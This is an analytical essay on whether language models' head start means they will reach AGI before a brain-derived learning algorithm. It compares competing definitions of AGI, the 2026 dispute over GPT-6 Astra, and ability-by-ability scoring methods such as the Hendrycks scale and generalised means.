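# Whether language models' head start means they will reach general intelligence before a brain-derived algorithm

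## The argument and the premises it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across cognitive work in general, though people disagree about the exact threshold. Large language models are currently ahead. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous amounts of human writing, then improve them with further training and software. Some researchers expect AGI to come instead from a learning algorithm taken from the human brain. The two approaches are different paradigms, meaning families of AI systems that each share a basic way of learning.

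According to the head-start argument, language models will reach AGI before a brain-derived algorithm does. Language models already do most of what human minds do, so they need only modest gains. Nobody has yet found the brain's algorithm, and whoever finds it must then show that it works and scale it up to a competitive size, while language models keep improving every few months.

### How developers build a frontier language-model system

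The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and audio, and then pretrain a model on it. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. For text, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm compares the prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, this produces a "base model" with very broad knowledge. Because the model learns to reproduce what people wrote, pretraining is a form of imitation learning.

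Post-training comes next. Its most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn high rewards. At first the rewards mostly came from people, who marked the answers they preferred, but developers increasingly rely on rewards that a computer can check. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by Transformer in July 2026, describes how the model enters a practice environment of coding tasks or mathematical proofs with clear right answers and tries one. It receives a reward if it passes, and otherwise adjusts and tries again. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this procedure, but most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

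Finally, developers give the model a web browser, a memory and a computer to operate, along with code ("scaffolding") that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and a fast phase of use that leaves the network unchanged. Developers update their models with further fine-tuning and access to outside databases, but this falls short of continual learning, in which a system gains lasting knowledge and skill from its own experience during use.

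"Frontier language-model system" here means the pretrained model together with all later training, the tools and the surrounding software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. So a critic who shows that larger models alone will fall short of general intelligence has not yet shown that the whole system will.

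### What a brain-derived algorithm would be

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make such an AI safe, has given the most developed account of the alternative. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the brain as having a large learning system, chiefly the cortex, that starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. A smaller set of evolved structures, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers this system by supplying rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes classes the whole as a "yet-to-be-invented" form of model-based reinforcement learning. Systems of this kind learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to choose, so they don't have to try everything. An AI built this way would be brain-like AGI, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran.

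A brain-derived algorithm is attractive because human beings already run it, so it certainly reaches human-level intelligence. No language model comes with that guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the real algorithm, and so far there are only guesses at it. The cortex consists of something like 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, says of it, "Nobody knows how it works." Dozens of theories assign jobs to the layers and contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are only toy models. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), which also aims to build AGI from brain principles, concedes that "we know very little about the brain at a computational level". Even the idea that the cortex starts from scratch is in dispute. Byrnes counts evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among those who would reject it, because they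 think evolution fitted the cortex with specialised modules.

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, the neuroscientist O'Reilly (2026) claims to explain how the cortex learns. He proposes that it constantly predicts what will happen next, and that each connection changes according to the difference between its activity during the prediction and its activity a tenth of a second later, when the outcome arrives. He cites a laboratory test on pairs of neurons. When their firing rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second across the two phases, the connection strengthened; when it fell from 50 to 25, the connection weakened; and when it held steady at either rate, nothing changed. The result at a steady 50 counts against the older view that joint activity by itself strengthens a connection, because that view predicts the largest gain there. The test is decent evidence about how a synapse changes, but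 it is far from showing how a mind works. O'Reilly calls his conclusion deliberately provocative and says that more experiments are essential to decide between the candidate explanations.

He argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation, the procedure that trains language models by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. He also thinks backpropagation is the only learning method that has been proven to scale. If he is right, a brain-derived system would differ from language models in its circuits, its rewards and what it predicts, but much less in the basic rule by which its connections change.

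Language models also have challengers that are not derived from the brain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found AMI Labs, where he is building "world models" that learn how the world works from sights and sounds. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are a dead end. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has started a company to train AI purely from its own trial and error, with no human data. Each venture has raised more than $1 billion, according to Transformer. Either could beat both language models and a brain-derived algorithm to general intelligence, so evidence against language models is not necessarily evidence for a brain-derived algorithm.

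### The premises, and who holds them

Written out, the head-start argument has four premises.

1. Current frontier systems already perform most human cognitive tasks.
2. Incremental gains along the same route will close what remains.
3. Somebody must still discover a brain-derived algorithm, validate it, and scale it until it can compete.
4. The incumbent keeps improving in the meantime.

Therefore the incumbent reaches AGI before a brain-derived algorithm does.

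OpenAI has made the boldest claim in support of premise 1. When it unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that "the AGI era" had come. The Australian specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed this. These systems excel at some tasks but fail at others that people find no harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found that they could converse fluently in many languages, complete well-defined coding tasks and answer graduate-level examination problems. It found that they could not carry out multi-day projects independently, do useful housework through robots, or do mathematics that takes novel insight.

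That last entry may have to be removed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was an odd superintelligence that still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. One reader objected that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. Both have a point, and the disagreement is partly about what belongs on the list of cognitive tasks.

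Byrnes rejects premise 1 on different grounds. He thinks admirers of language models confuse intelligence with book smarts. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He says today's systems fall "wildly, comically short". Very few individual humans would pass this test either, but he uses it because humans, alone and in groups, do manage such projects without an outside intelligence assigning them tasks.

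Almost no one disputes the first part of premise 3, that the algorithm is still undiscovered. The disagreement is about what happens after it is discovered. Byrnes expects the first impressive result to lead quickly to superintelligence, using very little computing power, so he expects most of the wait to come before that result. But he concedes that a new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things language models cannot, and "LLMs can do a lot". As language models improve, a new paradigm has to do more to attract that support.

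Premise 4 seems likely to hold in the short run. By late November 2026 OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user wanted. Such improvement is real, but it does not narrow all the gaps between the system and AGI equally.

Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think of language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them will agree, if asked directly, that important changes of method are possible, but will answer every other question as if none were coming. An article in Transformer took the same side more tentatively, judging it "increasingly likely" that language models will "cross some general intelligence threshold before another paradigm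 has the chance to pull ahead", because AI companies are redoubling their efforts to build AI that improves itself. Those efforts are weak evidence that the companies will succeed, and the same article noted that OpenAI had hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper behind today's standard architecture, to look for new ones.

### Why premise 2 carries most of the weight

One compact statement of the head-start argument comes from an opponent. Byrnes lists it among the objections to his own view: language models will have reached superintelligence "before any other paradigm can even put its shoes on". He does not reply that the challenger is faster than people think. He replies that language models will not get there at all, whatever data, reinforcement learning or scaffolding anyone adds, "not soon, not ever". He doesn't defend the claim at that point, and he says that he could be wrong and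 that people should plan for the possibility. (His underlying reason, in brief, is that imitation of human text runs out where human knowledge does.)

The reply goes to the right place. A lead is worth nothing on a road that stops short of the destination. If premise 2 is false, premise 1 can be true and premise 4 can stay true for decades, with language models getting steadily better at the things they can do and never acquiring the rest. A little arithmetic makes the same point. Let R stand for the possibility that the incumbent's route leads to AGI by increments at all. The chance that the incumbent arrives first by that route is

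P(first) = P(R) × P(first, given R).

Premises 3 and 4 affect only the second factor. Suppose they are very strong and put it at 95%. With P(R) at 90%, the incumbent wins about 86% of the time; with P(R) at 50%, about 48%. In the 50% case, even complete certainty that the brain-derived algorithm will be slow adds less than three percentage points. (The figures are only illustrative.)

Experts disagree most about premise 2, although those who reject it are often rejecting different claims. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) holds that AGI is unlikely to emerge from scaling language models alone, because they need vast amounts of data where people need a few examples and are so expensive to run. LeCun, before he left Meta, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Both statements are compatible with premise 2, which allows for better training and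 better tools as well as size. Byrnes's denial is broader, and if he is right, premise 2 is false.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes an intermediate position. Transformer quotes him as seeing a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If developers can add those ideas to their pretrained models, data and infrastructure, which would be absorption, language models will still reach general intelligence first, though not through incremental improvements alone. His estimate is therefore not a 50% chance that they lose. They lose only through replacement, in which a system that learns differently makes that core unnecessary. An early commenter on Byrnes's post raised absorption as an objection to his argument, suggesting that a weak, unfinished version of the new paradigm might be used alongside language models long before it could work on its own.

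Premises 3 and 4 are also not fully independent. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a language model good enough at research might invent its own successor, though he doubts it will happen soon. In that case, the progress of language models in premise 4 would shorten the long search in premise 3.

### First, soon and best

The argument concludes only that language models will reach AGI before a brain-derived algorithm does. That would hold if they got there in 2028, or if they took until 2060 and the brain's algorithm took until 2070. Someone can accept the argument and still expect a long wait for AGI. Byrnes rejects it, but he estimates that brain-like superintelligence is only 5 to 25 years away.

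Even if language models reach general intelligence first, a brain-derived system might need far less data and computing power and might soon overtake them. Transformer leaves open whether other approaches will prove more powerful in the long run, and its prediction concerns only "some" threshold of general intelligence, so it disagrees with Byrnes less than it seems to. Language models could learn to do most professional desk work and still never build a billion-dollar company unaided. In that case both would be right, each about a different threshold.

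### What a judge has to settle

Deciding whether the head-start argument is sound requires answering these questions in order, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Which definition of AGI marks the finish line?
2. Under that definition, how much of human cognition do current systems cover?
3. Will the remaining gaps close at the pace of the earlier ones, or do the last take longest?
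4. Can the incumbent's way of learning close them at all?
5. When might somebody discover a brain-derived algorithm?
6. How long would it then take to validate the algorithm and scale it?
7. Would the incumbent absorb the discovery, or would the discovery replace the incumbent?
8. How have leading technologies with a comparable head start fared against new rivals?
9. What probability do the answers give when put together?

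## Choosing a definition of AGI to judge against

"Language models are nearly general" is neither true nor false until somebody fixes what "general" means. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took a strong version of the claim, that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held under the family that counts performance on tasks. It failed under three others, and the economic family gave no answer without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The facts about the systems were the same each time. (One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, from sources of 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves little weight.)

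The same paper points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. A definition that includes the word "nearly" also needs a way to measure the shortfall. The definitions in common use differ on all of these.

### Four definitions and their tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ..." Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The AI takes tests adapted from those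 that psychologists give to people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks, such as recalling the gist of a film, are easy for humans. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

Because the definition weights abilities equally, its percentage summarizes breadth well but is a poor guide to how much work is left. "Mathematics" here means arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 already had the full 10% for it in 2025, so a model would gain nothing by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A system could also reach 90% with no ability to store new memories. It would resemble a brilliant person with profound amnesia, whom few employers would consider 90% as useful as an ordinary colleague.

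Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework co-written by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, compares systems with people who are skilled at each task. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled humans, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th, and a superintelligent one beats everybody, over "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones". (Metacognitive tasks involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning or judging how sure to be.) DeepMind placed the language models of the time in a lower category, "emerging" AGI. Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than picking people at random. The definition's weak point is the phrase "a wide range". A system that fails badly at some non-physical tasks could still be competent if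 the phrase means most of them, but a single serious gap would disqualify it if the phrase means nearly all.

François Chollet, who designs the ARC tests and co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, judges a system by how well it learns rather than how well it performs, because enough practice on a task can produce high performance in a system that learns poorly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets the bar for AGI at the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI in small unfamiliar games with no instructions. The AI has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, and ARC Prize compares the number of actions it uses with the median among people who finished the same level. This count measures how much experience of the game a system needs. A comparison based on energy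 would heavily favour humans. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, while Astra's runs through the test cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Steven Byrnes's test is whether an AI can run large projects by itself. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is a company that reaches $1 billion in annual revenue "with zero human intervention." Fortune (2026) objected to a similar test on grounds that also apply here. Building a successful company may not require every human cognitive skill, so an AI could pass without being general. Byrnes partly answers this objection, because the company is only an example. He also expects a single AGI design to be able to take up industrial design or operate a remote-controlled robot it has never used, working out how within hours, as a person would.

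Byrnes's definition is all-or-nothing. If an AI does 95% of a founder's work and a person makes a few decisions a week about what to do next, the AI looks very close to AGI for most purposes, but in Byrnes's view those decisions may be the part that requires general intelligence.

### The four definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test case because people have used several of these definitions to argue about whether it is AGI. The table includes ARC Prize's own verdict on the model. The other three verdicts are inferences from what is known about Astra and its predecessors.

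| Definition | Bar for AGI | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's range and level of ability | Predecessor GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra reasons better but keeps little of what it learns | Near on most abilities, far on lasting memory |
| Google DeepMind's "competent" level | The median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks | Above the median on many tasks, probably below it on long projects and lasting learning | Near; arguably there if "wide range" means "most" |
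| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can learn, learned as efficiently | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7% without | There on the test in one set-up, not on the definition |
| Byrnes | Large open-ended projects with no human help | People still choose the projects and supervise them | Far |

The DeepMind row is the least certain. Todd judges that almost anyone could beat the models of early 2026 at running a project longer than about two days, learning from more than about a week of experience, and knowing how confident to be. Astra has surely narrowed some of those gaps, but the gap in lasting learning remains because Astra loses what it works out during a session when the session ends.

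ARC Prize's lower score comes from a set-up in which every company's model gets the same plain interface and has to keep its own notes. The higher score comes from one in which Astra can preserve its private reasoning between moves, using software that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the plain conditions. But the head-start argument is about whole systems, including their surrounding software, so the higher score is the fairer one for judging language models. Even a perfect score would not show that a system meets the definition, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and "any skill a human can" covers far more than games of that kind. Tests can refute a claim about every skill if a system fails one, but they can't establish it, however many the system passes.

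Byrnes's definition is the easiest to apply. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Doing all of that at once is impressive, but somebody had asked for each task.

### The September 2026 dispute

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing by announcing an "AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AGI that would still be much stronger in some areas than others but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition is much less demanding than Byrnes's,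 and it excludes whatever people do away from a screen.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and he added that 400,000 more of them were coming online next. He did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

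Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang plainly did, though that does not make him wrong. But his incentive matters more because he named no standard that others could check, which leaves the claim resting entirely on his own judgement.

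ARC Prize had already declined to draw Huang's conclusion. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but wrote in the same passage that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, agreed with Huang's conclusion but not his method. It scored Astra against its own criteria, published in August 2025. Astra passed easily on writing its own software tools and narrowly on learning within a session, but Forrester judged its collaboration with people still limited. The firm concluded that AGI is here but "just barely competent".

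Writing the criteria down 13 months earlier was good practice, but they set a low bar. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, yet its first stage requires only effective action within a specific domain, under close supervision. A system could meet that description without being autonomous or general. Forrester calls this stage "competent AGI", which is almost the same name DeepMind gives to a level that requires the median skilled adult's performance over a wide range of tasks. Two people could therefore agree on everything Astra can do, yet one could truthfully call it a competent AGI under Forrester's scheme while the other denied it under DeepMind's.

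### Moving the bar up

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the term AGI acts as "a constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Forrester accuses independent critics of shifting the criteria now, by redefining AGI to be closer to superintelligence, and its main example is Marcus. He co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which only requires an AI to match a well-educated adult, but he measured Astra against ten much harder tasks. He thought Astra might complete one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

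Marcus can't have invented the tasks to keep Astra out, because they come from a bet he made at the end of 2024, before either Astra or the Hendrycks definition existed. He made it with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. But eight is a high bar. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, sorts the tasks into four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need expert ability, and four at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. An AI that passed all six of the easier ones would still need two from the hardest group. Marcus and Brundage say the criteria came from essays about AGI and about "intelligence on par with leading humans", which are different things. So failure on the list is only weak evidence that Astra doesn't meet the definition Marcus signed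 in 2025.

ARC Prize has a better defence. Before Astra appeared, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a saturated test would not mean AGI, although an unsolved one would show that AGI had not arrived. The foundation said the same after the test was beaten. Replacing a beaten test with a harder one is legitimate as long as the definition stays the same, because a test only samples what the definition covers. However, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. The roughly 500 members of the general public in its human comparison group for ARC-AGI-3 could not do that. Such a test would be useful for studying new capabilities, but making it a condition for AGI would raise the bar above the foundation's own definition.

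### Moving the bar down

The opposite error is to choose a definition to fit what already exists. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said, adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he had in mind agents launching a social application that many people use for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

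Fridman's definition is worded much like Byrnes's, but the two lead to opposite answers. A company can briefly reach a $1 billion valuation on enthusiasm, whereas bringing in $1 billion of revenue a year takes a business that keeps working. In his remark about Nvidia, Huang more or less concedes that AI doesn't meet the harder definition. By August, TechSpot reports, he was calling the AGI milestone senseless, and in September he again declared it reached, this time because of Astra. He may have had good reasons each time, but without a fixed definition, nobody can tell whether the evidence changed or the standard did.

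Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They are right that a high score on a familiar kind of test is weaker evidence of general intelligence than success at something new. But their claim that the original understanding was broadly stable for many years is too simple. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. An economic definition also isn't always weaker. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Todd takes to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost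 any job. He thinks current systems clearly don't meet that standard.

If a short-lived viral app is enough for AGI, language models have already reached it, but without the consequences that make people care who gets there first, such as AI that can take over most human work or speed up science. If the definition becomes stricter after every success, no amount of progress could show that the head-start argument is right.

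### One bar for both contenders

A fair comparison requires choosing a definition of AGI first, writing down what evidence would satisfy it, and then applying it to both language models and a brain-derived algorithm. It is easy to forget to apply it to the brain-derived algorithm, because that algorithm doesn't exist yet and can't be tested.

The choice of definition also affects the two approaches differently. On Byrnes's account, a brain-derived system would begin knowing almost nothing. It would at first score close to zero on the Hendrycks tests, so its timeline under that definition has to include the time it needs to learn what an educated adult knows. Under ARC Prize's definition it might qualify much earlier, as soon as someone could show that it learned new skills as efficiently as a person. Language models, by contrast, gained knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics early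 on from pretraining (these supplied two-thirds of GPT-4's score in 2023), but they still lack lasting learning.

Language models and brain-derived systems should be judged against the same definition. An advocate of language models breaks this rule by crediting them with most of human cognition because of exam-style tests, while refusing to count a brain-derived system until it outsells them. A critic who accepts a promising laboratory demonstration from a brain-derived system, but requires language models to build a billion-dollar company, breaks it too. Someone undecided between definitions can run the whole argument twice, applying the educated adult standard to both systems the first time and Byrnes's standard of building a company unaided the second.

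## Measuring how much of human cognition current systems cover

The educated-adult standard of Hendrycks and colleagues is the only definition in use that comes with published scores for language models on each ability. They divided each of their ten abilities into narrower ones, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. They then judged which of the tasks OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) could do.

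### The scores, ability by ability

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
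| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that a question is about a Napoleonic campaign that never happened | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
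| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, but its scores for storing lasting memories, retrieving them and speed did not change. Of the 43 points it still lacked, 16 were for sight and sound, including six for holding images and sounds in working memory. Another ten were for storing lasting memories, seven for speed and six for retrieval. GPT-5 lost most of its retrieval points because it hallucinated, stating false things with confidence. Reasoning and general knowledge made up the remaining four.

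These totals are informed judgements more than measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand, and accept that different graders could give different scores. The list of abilities is more trustworthy, because psychologists drew it up for other purposes and nobody could tailor it to favour a particular model. But Aguilera Briones points out that later choices, such as how to adapt each test to a machine and how much weight to give it, were not independent in this way.

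Test scores may also mean something different for a language model than for a person. Someone who answers calculus questions well usually understands calculus, but a language model may have seen nearly identical questions in training. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that new evidence is needed before an AI's score can be interpreted like a person's. It cites a study that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and found that this ranking did not match one based on their behavior in corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This is a strong reason for caution about questionnaires, where a model describes itself, but a weaker one for geometry problems, which a model cannot solve by describing itself flatteringly.

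The biggest limitation is that the scores are old. GPT-5's 57% was the state of the art in August 2025. The Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so GPT-6 Astra has no published score on this scale. It would probably score between 57% and 90%, the most that a system without lasting memory can get.

### Whether an average is the right total

The total of 57 is an average, and averages let strengths pay for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

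M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here the x_i are the scores as percentages, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. At p = 0.5 it takes the square root of each score, averages the roots, and squares the result. GPT-5's ten roots add up to 70.05, so their average is 7.005, and squaring that gives a total of 49. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

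The next table shows this calculation for GPT-5, using the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, and for two hypothetical versions that differ only in memory storage.

| p | Actual GPT-5 (storage 0%) | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 50 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 39 | 54 |

A single zero has this effect because anything multiplied by zero is zero. When one score in ten is zero and p is positive, M_p equals the same mean of the other nine multiplied by 0.9^(1/p). That multiplier is 0.9 at p = 1, 0.81 at p = 0.5, 0.35 at p = 0.1 and less than 0.00003 at p = 0.01, so the total approaches zero as p does, even if the other nine scores are perfect.

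The middle column shows that the strict total depends too heavily on whether a grader records an ability as absent or barely present. A rise from 0% to 1% in memory storage is too small for any user to notice, yet it lifts the total from 0 to 39. The rise from 1% to 30% is much more useful but adds far less.

Fourati's own figures have this problem too. He reports 58% for GPT-5 at p = 1 (one point above the published table), 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0. Any zero among the scores would make the p = 0 result 0%, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on which number he chose. A number a hundred times smaller would have given 10%. He prefers to average M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. In support, he notes that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of unfamiliar puzzles from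 ARC Prize, where it scored between about 10% and 18% depending on the version.

The match looks like a coincidence, because GPT-5's low figure on Fourati's measure comes mostly from its lack of memory, which a short puzzle hardly tests. A system with nine perfect scores and a true zero for memory would get only about 36% on his measure, but could still do very well on puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that something close to this has since happened.

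Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a different objection to the average. He thinks general intelligence resembles a biological species, whose members share a bundle of traits because shared ancestry and reproduction keep the traits together. Human abilities similarly support one another. Memory lets people accumulate knowledge, and if someone's reasoning declines, so do their mathematics, reading and planning. A checklist with equal weights ignores these connections. It penalises slowness as much as a failure to retain anything, even though only the second defect stops a system from building on its experience.

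Reynolds offers illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans. Reasoning gets 14% and speed only 6%. Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 64, because they favour reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and writing, where language models are strong, and reduce the weight of memory storage to 7%. So they don't reflect his own complaint about memory.

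His second proposal is to teach a system something, end the session, and test it after a delay with no access to the earlier conversation. If a reasoning score fell from 70% to 30% overnight, he would conclude that the first score had measured something temporary. Nobody can calculate the result from existing scores, because they come from tests taken in one sitting.

The ordinary average is still useful despite both objections. The first premise of the head-start argument is that current systems already do most of what human minds do, and an average is a reasonable measure of "most". GPT-5's average was just past halfway, and its successors' averages are probably well beyond that. But the educated-adult definition requires a score of 100%, so a system that entirely lacks one ability has not reached AGI, however high its average. It is therefore a mistake to use the average to support the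 first premise and then treat the missing ability as negligible when defending the second premise, that incremental gains will close the remaining gap.

### When one ability stands in for another

Users often don't notice that a language model has no lasting memory, because it can read an enormous amount of text at once. A programmer can give it a whole codebase at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness by compensating for it. Their other example is web search, which prevents many hallucinations by letting a model look facts up but doesn't make the model's own recall more reliable.

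Models are getting better at using long contexts, which stand in for memory. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's "eight-needle" test, which checks whether a model can find material planted in a very long text, at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. These results would probably add nothing to a model's score on the Hendrycks scale, because GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and for working memory in text.

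Critics and advocates disagree about whether abilities that depend on added supports, known as contortions, should count. Reynolds would test models without the supports. He argues that if a model answers well with a database and hallucinates without it, the score was measuring the database. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test the whole system, because developers don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the bare model. They concede that this makes the same model seem more intelligent when it is given better software, as if a person became cleverer by using a calculator.

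Burnell and colleagues have the better policy for comparing whole systems. If a database did everything that memory does, it would not matter that it was a database. But the substitutes for memory do only part of what memory does. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. In September 2026 Forrester argued that AGI had arrived, but still wrote that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build shared context as a colleague does. A good test of any such substitute is to keep extending the task until a person with the real ability would clearly do better.

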